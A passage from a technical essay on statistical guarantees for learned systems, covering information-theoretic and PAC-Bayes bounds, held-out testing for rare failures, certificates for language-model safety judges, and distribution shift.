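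In theory, weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits, so I(W; S) can be infinite. Suppose the data are n real numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and the algorithm returns their average. This average is a well-behaved estimate of the mean, but the sample determines every digit of it, so the mutual information is infinite. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the output reduces the mutual information to ½ ln(1 + 1/(ns²)) nats. With n = 50,000 and s = 0.001, that is about 1.5 nats. Each further tenfold reduction in s adds about 2.3 nats, without limit, while the output barely changes.

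### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the infinity by starting from n pairs of examples. For each pair, a fair coin toss selects one example for training and leaves the other unused. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the information that the trained model gives about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all the pairs. A coin toss contains at most ln 2 nats, so CMI is at most n ln 2, about 0.69 nats per example. For a loss between 0 and 1,

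expected gap ≤ √( 2 · CMI / n )

At the maximum CMI, this bound is finite but vacuous, at 1.18. An algorithm that outputs the average of real numbers reaches that maximum, because almost surely no two selections from the pairs have the same average, so the output determines every coin toss. The bound is tighter for an algorithm whose output depends on only k of its training examples, since its CMI is at most k ln(2n), as Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) recall in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*. For k = 20 and n = 50,000, this limits the expected gap to 9.6 percentage points.

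*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that an algorithm can also embed training data in its output, for instance in the last digits of the weights, without changing its statistical behavior. This increases both kinds of information. Steinke and Zakynthinou address the problem with evaluated CMI, which measures only the information about the coin tosses in the model's losses on the pairs.

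### Learnable problems on which the bounds stay large

Some stochastic convex optimization problems, in which the loss is convex in the weights, are easy to learn but still give large information bounds. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) shows why in a simple case. Each example z is a unit vector with D coordinates, each either 1/√D or −1/√D, and the loss is minus the inner product of the weights w and z. With a penalty of ½‖w‖², training returns the average of the training examples.

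With 50,000 training examples in five million dimensions, and each sign decided by a fair coin, the inner product of the weights with a fresh example has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.000002. The inner product with a training example has mean 1/n, or 0.00002, which is ten standard deviations higher. Someone who sees the weights can therefore tell which example in nearly every pair was used for training, so CMI is close to its maximum. This loss has a range of 2, so the CMI bound is about 2.35, while the actual expected gap is 0.00002. CMI can be very high even when the model's loss is almost the same on training and fresh examples, because it measures how reliably one can recognize the training examples.

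Researchers then asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the problem. In 2023 Haghifam and colleagues found a convex problem on which gradient descent generalizes but even evaluated-CMI bounds do not shrink as the sample grows. The same year, Livni proved that every accurate learner on a problem with squared loss has high mutual information with its data. Attias and colleagues extended this to CMI in 2024, using the inner-product loss without the penalty. For every learner whose risk is within ε of the best possible, there is a distribution on which CMI is at least on the order of 1/ε². The best learners also need on the order of 1/ε² examples, so CMI/n, and with it the bound, does not fall as the sample grows.

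Sefidgaran and colleagues reply that the failure comes from measuring the information in the full model. They multiply the weights by a random matrix to project them into far fewer dimensions, add noise, and compute the CMI of this compressed model. Their bound adds a term for how much the compression changes the gap. On the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, the bound is on the order of 1/√n in any number of dimensions. For the inner-product loss with inputs and weights of length at most 1, it is 8/√n, or 3.6 points for 50,000 examples, and projecting to a single dimension is enough to obtain it.

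This repairs the method on the published counterexamples but gives no new guarantee for them. With the inner-product loss, the gap is at most the distance between the sample's average and the true mean, which averages at most 1/√n. This elementary argument gives a bound eight times tighter without measuring any information. Sefidgaran and colleagues also treat some non-convex problems with a generalized linear form, where their bound shrinks more slowly. They leave more general settings open.

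Yueksel's results limit another possible repair, which is to use loss-difference CMI. This measure uses only the difference between the model's losses on the two examples in each pair, so it contains even less information than evaluated CMI. Yueksel proves that for a family of convex problems, including a form of logistic regression with a penalty, every accurate learner whose sample size is of the optimal order still reveals on the order of n bits in the worst case. The usual bound multiplies this information by the full range of the loss, although the typical difference is much smaller. Scaling by the typical difference instead gives a bound of the right order, but the typical difference alone gives such a bound without the information term.

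### What these bounds certify in practice

Stability gives explicit guarantees for linear models with a strong enough penalty, and it explains why gradient descent generalizes on convex losses. None of these theorems gives a useful γ for a deep network trained in the ordinary way.

An engineer can enforce stability through differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the probabilities of a randomized algorithm's outputs. Feldman and Vondrák show that if the predictions are differentially private with parameter η, then γ is at most e^η − 1 for the loss averaged over the algorithm's randomness. For η = 0.05, the expected gap is at most 5.1 points for any architecture. Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy. On the problems Yueksel studied, an accurate learner whose sample size is of the optimal order can't have a very small η unless the privacy guarantee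 allows a substantial probability of failure.

Estimating CMI for an actual network requires training it repeatedly with different coin tosses, and having an unused labeled example for each one used in training. With 50,000 unused examples, an engineer could test the finished detector instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, the detector's risk would be at most 0.7 points above the measured error, with 99% confidence and without any assumption about how training works. Bousquet and colleagues acknowledge that such a test estimates the risk very well, and present stability as a way to estimate it with little or no additional data.

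## Testing on held-out data: what a sample can show about rare failures

A held-out set consists of labeled data that the engineer used neither to train nor to select the model. Because the model is fixed before it is tested on these data, the bound requires no union over the hypothesis class and does not depend on the size of the class. The number of test images required is therefore the same for a detector with ten million weights as for a rule with one.

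*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the test as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a model, and the verifier draws fresh examples and uses the number of errors to bound the model's risk. Langford says the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution D.

### The exact binomial limit

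If the detector's true error rate is p, the number of errors on n independent test images has a binomial distribution:

P(at most k errors) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. This probability falls as p rises. After observing k errors, the engineer takes as the upper limit the largest p for which the probability is still at least δ. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. The limit is too low only if the true rate made a count of k or fewer less likely than δ. Such unusually low counts have a total probability below δ, so the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every value of p.

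In the first section's example, with 21 errors on 1,060 images (2%) and δ = 0.01, the exact upper limit on the true error rate is about 3.2%, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 6.7%. The difference is smaller at high error rates. In Langford's example, a rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. With δ = 0.1 split equally between the two ends, the exact interval for the rule's error rate is 30% to 47%, and the Hoeffding-type interval is 26% to 50%.

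With no errors the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the limit is

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

By the rule of three, no failures in n independent tests means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/n. The 3 is ln 20, rounded. Three thousand error-free images therefore support a limit of 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million error-free images to support the same limit, because the allowance it adds to the observed failure rate shrinks only as 1/√n.

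Many researchers instead report the average plus or minus two standard errors, an interval that relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). If a model makes no errors on the test, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the test established an error rate of exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares this interval with alternatives in simulations. They draw 100 true performance levels from a prior distribution and count how often each method's interval contains the true value. On small samples, only Bayesian credible intervals and the Wilson interval, a corrected normal approximation, contained it at the stated rate.

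The simulations average over many performance levels, so they don't show that a method is safe at every level. When n tests produce no errors, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.7/n. A system with a true failure rate of 2.8/n passes all n tests about 6% of the time, and the limit is then too low. The Clopper–Pearson limit is often higher than necessary, but its coverage never falls below the stated level.

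### How many tests a low rate requires

The table gives the number of independent tests needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a target.

| Failures observed | Rate below 10⁻³ | Rate below 10⁻⁶ | Rate below 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| 3 | 7,800 | 7.8 million | 7.8 billion |
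| 10 | 17,000 | 17 million | 17 billion |

The target rate has by far the largest effect on the number of tests needed. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the numbers in the first row by about half, and allowing three failures multiplies the number of tests by only 2.6.

The engineer must choose the row before testing. Suppose she plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,700. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻³ would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If she repairs the detector after the failure, she has a new model and must restart the count from zero.

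### Why testing cannot establish ultra-low rates

Aviation engineers faced the case in the last column decades ago, because safety requirements for flight-control computers are often near 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing would be needed to demonstrate such rates. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours of operation. On average, a single test copy would take over a million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. Even then, one failure would be far too few for a precise estimate.

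They then considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers remove bugs. In one published experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even on the generous assumption that the trend continues, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

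The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, so Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day in use and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it needs only 1.3 years of testing for the same mission requirement. An image classifier can also run much faster in a test than on the road. But someone has to determine the right answer for each input, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program. At one second per image, checking three billion images would take 95 years of uninterrupted work.

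Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an observer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀. The observer therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds that the system will survive another billion.

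An observer who starts out more confident needs less testing, but only because they already believe most of the conclusion. In one example, a system has run for 1,000 hours, and the observer wants a 50% chance that it will last a million more. To reach that figure, the observer must have believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test adds only four percentage points.

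Littlewood and Strigini also examined other sources of evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, an observer who knew nothing else about it should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Running several independently written programs and taking a vote has limited benefit, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Debugging brings diminishing returns. In the test records of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

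*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. This would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test must show about the fatality rate | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
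|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Its value to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| That it is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 |

The distance in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a true improvement of 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles. These figures also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although better cars have been lowering it for decades.

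### Replies, and the assumption each one adds

One response is to count a more frequent event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) replied to Kalra and Paddock's driving study that testers should count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated that about a million miles would then be enough. Kalra and Paddock's own figure is 1.6 million miles without a reported crash. Counting crashes adds the assumption that an automated car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. A car that never hits anything while parking but occasionally fails to brake at full speed would violate this assumption.

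Conservative Bayesian inference makes limited use of prior evidence. The assessor doesn't have to supply a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that the system is free of faults and never fails. The calculation then uses the least favorable prior that agrees with this belief, which places the remaining probability just above the target rate p. After n failure-free tests, the probability that the rate exceeds p is at most

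(1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ / ( θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

For a target of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, θ = 0.5 requires 2.9 million tests, barely fewer than the 3 million required by the rule of three. With θ = 0.9 the requirement falls to 750,000, and with θ = 0.95 no tests are needed.

The method therefore depends on good grounds for a high θ. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), observing that proofs and careful development are evidence of possible perfection rather than of any particular nonzero failure rate. Perfection is a reasonable hypothesis for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a detector that has already mislabeled 2% of its test images.

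Importance sampling makes dangerous inputs more common in the test than in use and corrects for this afterward. If testers draw inputs from a distribution q instead of D, they weight each failure on an input x by D(x)/q(x), and the weighted average estimates the failure rate under D. Suppose one road scene in 10,000 has fog at night, and the detector handles 3,000 such scenes without error. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on them is at most 0.1%, so they contribute at most 10⁻⁷ to its overall rate. Random sampling from D would need about 30 million scenes to include as many. But the testers must know how common fog at night is, and the result covers only failures in those conditions. If the detector also fails on some pattern of road markings that nobody thought to sample, the estimate will be too low.

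Rare-event simulation can estimate lower failure rates by dividing a failure into stages. In splitting, for example, the simulator first estimates how often a car comes within ten meters of a pedestrian, then restarts from those situations to estimate how often it comes within five, and so on. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the probability of the failure is their product, 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the standard error is about 28% of the estimate. Direct simulation would need about 12 billion runs to match that precision.

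This requires a measure of closeness to failure that rises before a failure occurs. Physical distance works for collisions, but Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software often has no such measure, because it fails on specific combinations of events instead of under gradually increasing stress. The simulator must also be accurate. Their 2011 article accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but says that confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy. If the judging program has a 1% chance of overlooking the relevant failure, no number of tests without a recorded failure can by itself justify more than about 99% confidence.

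They also deny setting a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴, though others often attribute one to them. They think the level one can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

### Reusing a test set

The binomial limit holds for a model that does not depend on the test data. An engineer who tests 1,000 models that she listed beforehand can still use the limit if she replaces δ with δ/1,000. If the best model makes no errors, the limit at 95% confidence rises from 3/n to 9.9/n.

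The situation is much worse if earlier test results influence later models. Suppose she tests 1,000 models that label images by coin toss, using the same 10,000 test images each time. She reverses every model that scored below 50% and combines all of them by majority vote. The vote labels about 60% of the test images correctly, although its accuracy on new images is 50%. A union bound over the 1,001 models she tested would allow a gap of only 2.4 points for δ = 0.01. That bound doesn't apply, because she used the test set as training data, and the vote could have been any of 2^1000 different models depending on the results. A union bound over all of those allows a gap of 19 points.

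In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. The engineer never sees the held-out images and submits each model to a program, which compares its error on the training set with its error on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program returns only the training error. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out error with random noise added. The noise hides the effect of any one image, which makes the answers differentially private, and the resulting stability limits the overfitting. The number of adaptive questions the program can answer reliably grows roughly with the square of the held-out set's size, whereas using a fresh portion of the set for each question gives only linear growth. Because of the noise, the method suits error rates of several percent better than claims that depend on having seen no failures.

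In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether years of reuse had made standard benchmarks misleading. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and evaluated many published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a gain of one point on the old set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder, not because of reuse. Reuse had distorted the results far less than the coin-tossing example permits. But a seemingly minor difference in how the images were collected had changed the error rate by much more than sampling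 error, and a binomial limit accounts only for sampling error.

### Held-out and PAC-Bayes bounds on the same data

A PAC-Bayes or Occam bound lets the engineer train on all the data. Langford points out that for some learning problems, the extra examples would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. In his experiments with decision trees, an Occam bound computed on all the data was sometimes tighter than the bound from testing on a held-out fifth of it, mainly for the smaller datasets.

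Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, looked for the conditions most favorable to PAC-Bayes. They created yes-or-no classification problems with a single numerical input and 30 to 60 examples each, and used 80,000 such problems to tune a separate learning method for each bound. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than held-out tests evaluated with the Chernoff bound, a common approximation to the binomial limit. The exact binomial limit, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, was tighter than all of them. However, the models trained on that 40% had about twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes models.

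They also proved that part of the disadvantage comes from the standard PAC-Bayes argument itself. When the posterior equals the prior, the bound it gives can be no tighter than the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact limit. For example, if a model makes one error on 18 held-out examples, the upper bound on its error rate at 90% confidence is 20% with the exact limit, 24% with the Chernoff bound, and 35% with the Langford–Seeger bound at zero divergence.

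PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when labels are so scarce that setting some aside would noticeably harm the model. With thousands of labeled examples, a held-out test usually gives a much better guarantee with little loss of accuracy. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment on handwritten digits, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate was 16%, while a held-out test put the error rate at about 3%.

For rare failures the difference is even larger. Certifying a rate of 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence and no observed errors takes about 12 million examples under the Langford–Seeger bound, even at zero divergence, compared with 3 million under the exact limit. Each nat of divergence adds roughly a million examples, so a posterior with a divergence of 5,144 nats, like the one for Dziugaite and Roy's smallest network, would require more than five billion.

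## How a certificate is misread: the example of a safety judge

Labels for whether a language model's response is harmful are often scarce, because people have to read and judge each response. Many developers leave most of this work to a safety judge, a second language model that classifies each response as safe or unsafe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, computed certificates for such judges. One of them amounts to the following statement, almost every part of which is easy to misread: with 95% confidence, the judge disagrees with the human label on at most 16.9% of new responses from the same source.

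### How the certificate works

Lamb and colleagues started from five guardrail models, which are language models already trained to judge safety. Two are from the Llama Guard 3 family and three are from the Qwen3Guard family, and they range from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The researchers adapted each model to four collections of labeled examples.

| Benchmark | What the judge classifies | Training examples | Certified error, five judges |
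|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Responses of ten language models to jailbreak attempts | 792 | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | User prompts, without responses | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts together with responses | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | Responses of one small model to provocative prompts | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% |

The certificate is a Langford–Seeger bound in which a description length replaces the divergence, as in the Occam bound. The guardrail model is fixed in advance, so only the change to it counts toward the description length. With standard LoRA, that change takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Lamb and colleagues therefore used a more compact method that trains as few as one number per layer. For the 32 layers of the larger Llama Guard model, these numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each, but each layer also needs a 16-bit scale factor to turn the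 stored number back into a weight, which brings the total to 576 bits. Their variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale factor for all layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

The judge with the 16.9% certificate is the largest Qwen3Guard model. Its description takes roughly 100 bits, including the random seed. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger bound is about 88/300,567, or 0.0003. This adds 0.9 percentage points to a training error of about 16.0%. On Egida, a description of the same length adds about 21 points because there are only 792 examples.

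| Judge, on BeaverTails | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights | 14.6% | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 14.6% | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 14.1% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 14.0% | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

Every standard LoRA judge in the table has a certificate of 100%. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the label. Those certificates are lower, at 12.9% to 16.0% on BeaverTails, but they are not error rates.

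Counting 300,567 examples overstates the evidence, because they are not independent. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the full dataset of 333,963 labeled examples contains only 99,734 distinct pairs of prompt and response, because several people labeled each pair, and only 16,851 distinct prompts. If each prompt, with all its responses and labels, counted as a single example, the same formula would give a certificate of about 20% instead of 16.9%.

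The guardrail model must also be independent of the certification examples. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of its training data including these benchmarks. They also note that the certificate no longer holds if the generator, its settings or the mix of prompts changes, and that they tested no judge with more than 8 billion weights.

### Comparison with a held-out test

Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with bounds from held-out tests, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. With very few held-out examples, the certificate was tighter by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter than the certificate once they set aside about 10% of the data on these two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

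The comparison slightly favors PAC-Bayes, because it uses a Chernoff-type limit for the held-out test instead of the tighter exact binomial limit. A tenth of the Egida sample is 79 examples. If a judge makes 12 errors on them, the Chernoff-type limit is 27% and the exact limit is 23%. Both are well below the best PAC-Bayes certificate of 36%.

Lamb and colleagues object that two judges with the same measured error on a held-out test get the same bound, even if one has a thousand-bit update and the other a million-bit update. This is a drawback for a researcher studying how complexity affects generalization, but not for an engineer who wants to know how often the judge errs, because the held-out evidence for both judges is equally good.

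### The meaning of 95% confidence

The remaining 5% is δ, the chance that the sample was misleading. It is not the chance that the judge errs on the next response, which the certificate allows to be as high as 16.9%.

Confusing the confidence level with the judge's accuracy is most harmful when δ is very small. If Lamb and colleagues had set δ to one in a million, the BeaverTails certificate would have risen by less than a tenth of a point. A vendor could then truthfully advertise "99.9999% confidence" for a judge that gets about one response in six wrong.

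### Errors concentrated on one kind of input

The 16.9% is an average over responses, and the judge's errors may all fall on one kind of response. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm, some of which make up less than 6% of the unsafe responses, or about 3% of all responses. A judge could miss every response in such a category and still satisfy the certificate.

An engineer could certify each category separately, with δ/14 for each. A category with 10,000 examples would then have a certificate of about 21% if the judge's training error on it were 16%. Rarer categories would have looser certificates. Each certificate would still cover only the average error within its category, so it would not rule out a phrasing that the judge always gets wrong.

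### Missed harm and false alarms

The error rate counts both harmful responses that the judge accepts and harmless ones that it flags. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that always answers "safe" catches none of them, yet its error rate is 1%, far below any in the tables above.

On BeaverTails, where 55% of the labels are "unsafe", always answering "unsafe" gives an error rate of about 45%, so a certificate of 16.9% shows that the judge has learned something. But if all its errors were missed harm, it could miss up to 0.169/0.554, or 31%, of the unsafe responses. Where only 1% of responses are harmful, guaranteeing that the judge misses at most a tenth of them would require a certified error of 0.1%, unless the engineer bounds missed harm separately. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) offers a more detailed bound of this kind,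 based on the confusion matrix, which records how often a model mistakes each class for each other class.

The distinction also matters when an engineer uses a judge to measure how often another model produces harmful responses. Suppose again that the true rate is 1%. One judge flags nothing, and another flags every harmful response and 1% of the harmless ones. Both have an error rate of about 1%, but the first flags none of the responses and the second flags about 2%.

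Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, therefore estimate two rates from a small set of human labels. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Then

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · (true failure rate)

To certify that the true rate is below a limit, they require the flagged share to be below this formula's value at that limit, minus an allowance for sampling error in all the estimates.

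This works poorly for rare failures. Suppose the limit is 1% and the engineer has 10,000 verdicts from a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, both estimated from 100 human labels. At the limit, the judge would flag 5.85% of responses. After the allowance, a model passes only if the judge flags less than about 2.2% of its responses. But the judge flags 5% of harmless responses, so even a model that almost never fails would not pass. Without a judge, 300 human labels with no failures would be enough by the rule of three. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which adding the judge's verdicts gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone.

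### Labels, loss and harm

The certificate bounds how often the judge disagrees with the labels, which Lamb and colleagues treat as the true answers. Ji and colleagues report that the annotators of BeaverTails agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels. If this is the chance that two annotators label a response the same way, then they disagree about 18% of the time. Any judge must then disagree with at least half that share of the labels, about 9%, because it can give only one verdict on a response that annotators label differently. More than half of the certified 16.9% may therefore come from differences of opinion among people.

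Using different annotators would change the target labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models acting as annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples. The paper estimates that relabeling the dataset's smaller version, which has about 30,000 examples, could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

Mistakes that the annotators share are more dangerous, because a judge that repeats them is scored as correct. If no annotator recognizes that an innocent-looking recipe produces a toxic gas, a judge that calls the recipe safe has zero loss on that example.

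The 0–1 loss also gives every error the same weight, whether the judge overlooks an insult or instructions for a weapon. A bound on the error rate limits expected harm only if the harm from a single error is also limited. If no error causes more harm than C, the average harm from the judge's errors is at most 0.169 · C per response. If the worst error is a million times as harmful as an ordinary one, this bound equals the harm from 169,000 ordinary errors per response, which is too high to provide any assurance of safety.

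### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses. Even a rate of 10⁻⁶ means about 1,000 failures over 10⁹ uses. The judge's 16.9% certificate allows an expected 169,000 wrong verdicts per million responses.

The multiplication is valid even if failures are not independent, but dependent failures may come in bursts. If a million users copy the same deceptive prompt, the judge may fail on every copy or on none.

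Avoiding even one failure is a much stricter requirement. For a 95% chance of no failures in a billion independent uses, the failure rate must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 60 billion tests without a failure.

### Vacuous bounds and tight bounds

On BeaverTails, the judges with vacuous certificates were the most accurate. The larger Llama Guard model with standard LoRA mislabeled 14.0% of 33,396 test responses. Lamb and colleagues reported the configuration with the lowest test error out of six, so the exact binomial limit must use δ/6 instead of δ. If the test examples are independent, that limit is about 14.5%, which is lower than every LoRA-GT certificate. The judge's 100% certificate reflects a long description and is not evidence that the judge is unreliable. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021)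 proves that, in a constructed case, a bound derived from PAC-Bayes stays close to 1 even though the true generalization error is negligible.

An engineer who chose judges by their certificates could therefore choose badly. On Egida, Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of selecting a LoRA-GT configuration for the smaller Llama Guard model. The configuration with the lowest certificate had a bound of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%, while the one with the lowest error on held-out data had a bound of 56.8% and a test error of 16.8%. The difference in test error is only seven mistakes in 196 test examples and may be due to chance, but an engineer comparing the certificates would have expected the first configuration to be much better.

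A tight certificate does not explain why a judge generalizes, either. The 100-bit description covers only the final adjustment, while nearly all of the judge's ability comes from the guardrail model, whose complexity does not enter the bound. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) similarly argues that non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks often fail to show why a model generalizes, and that they depend only on how well models drawn from the prior already perform.

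In 39 of 40 cases, the methods with shorter descriptions had tighter certificates, which Lamb and colleagues see as an insight. Much of this agreement follows from the formula for the certificate, which includes the description length.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) points out that a good numerical result also depends on an implicit assumption about the data and the algorithm. For the judges, the assumption is that a very small change to the guardrail model is enough for the new task. This assumption was wrong for the smaller Llama Guard model on Aegis, where the LoRA-GT judge had a test error of 28.2%, compared with 11.8% for the standard LoRA judge.

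### Choosing the best of many certificates

Lamb and colleagues report the lowest certificate among several settings for each guardrail model and account for the choice by including it in the description. Choosing among K settings adds log₂ K bits, rounded up, so even a thousand settings would add only 10 bits. On Egida, those 10 bits would raise the certificate by about one point.

This correction does not account for choosing among the guardrail models. An engineer who picks the largest Qwen3Guard judge because it has the lowest of the five certificates needs to add another ln 5, or 1.6 nats, which raises the certificate by about 0.01 points on BeaverTails and 0.2 points on Egida.

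Leaving out the correction can matter much more when the certificates come from separate samples. Suppose 100 vendors each certify a judge on their own independent sample, and each certificate has a 5% chance of being false. The probability that all 100 hold is 0.6%. A buyer who picks the lowest certificate is especially likely to get a false one, because a sample with few of a judge's errors by chance produces a low certificate. For the buyer to be 95% confident in whichever certificate they choose, each vendor would have to use δ = 0.0005, which adds 4.6 nats to the complexity term.

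## When deployment differs from training: distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution D that a bound assumes and the distribution D′ of the system's inputs in use. It occurs for the pedestrian detector if the engineers test it on images from dry, sunny cities and the manufacturer then sells the car in northern Norway.

### Where the proof fails

If the test images come from D, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the measured error and R_D(h), the risk under D, with high probability. The engineer then treats R_D(h) as the error rate in use, which is wrong when the cars encounter images from D′ instead. The rest of the proof still holds. More test images tighten the bound on R_D(h), but they don't reduce the difference between R_D(h) and R_D′(h). PAC-Bayes, compression and stability bounds fail as guarantees under D′ for the same reason.

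Part of the guarantee survives if everything that occurs under D′ can also occur under D. Let M be the largest value of the density ratio D′(z)/D(z) over all examples z, where an example is an input together with its label. Then

R_D′(h) = Σ [D′(z)/D(z)] · D(z) · ℓ(h, z) ≤ M · R_D(h)

so the failure rate in use is at most the failure rate in testing times M. Suppose the detector fails only on people in a certain reflective suit, who appear in one test scene in a million. Its failure rate in testing is 10⁻⁶. If road workers in some city adopt the suit and such scenes become 100,000 times more common, the detector fails in 10% of scenes.

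The engineer can also use the inequality to calculate how much extra testing a shift requires. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1% in use when M is 1,000, the engineer must show a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ under D, which takes three million error-free tests instead of the 3,000 needed without a shift. If some inputs in use had no chance of appearing in the test, M is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

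Under a second, additive inequality, R_D′(h) is at most R_D(h) plus the total variation distance between D and D′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If that distance is 0.05, a detector with a 2% error rate on D has an error rate of at most 7% on D′. This inequality is useless for rare failures, because a limit near 10⁻⁶ would require a distance of no more than about 10⁻⁶.

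### Three kinds of shift

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The probability of each label, given the input | More snow |
| Label shift | How common each label is | The distribution of inputs within each label | More pedestrians, who look the same as before |
| Concept shift | The probability of a label, given the input | Possibly the inputs | A new rule that people on scooters count as pedestrians |

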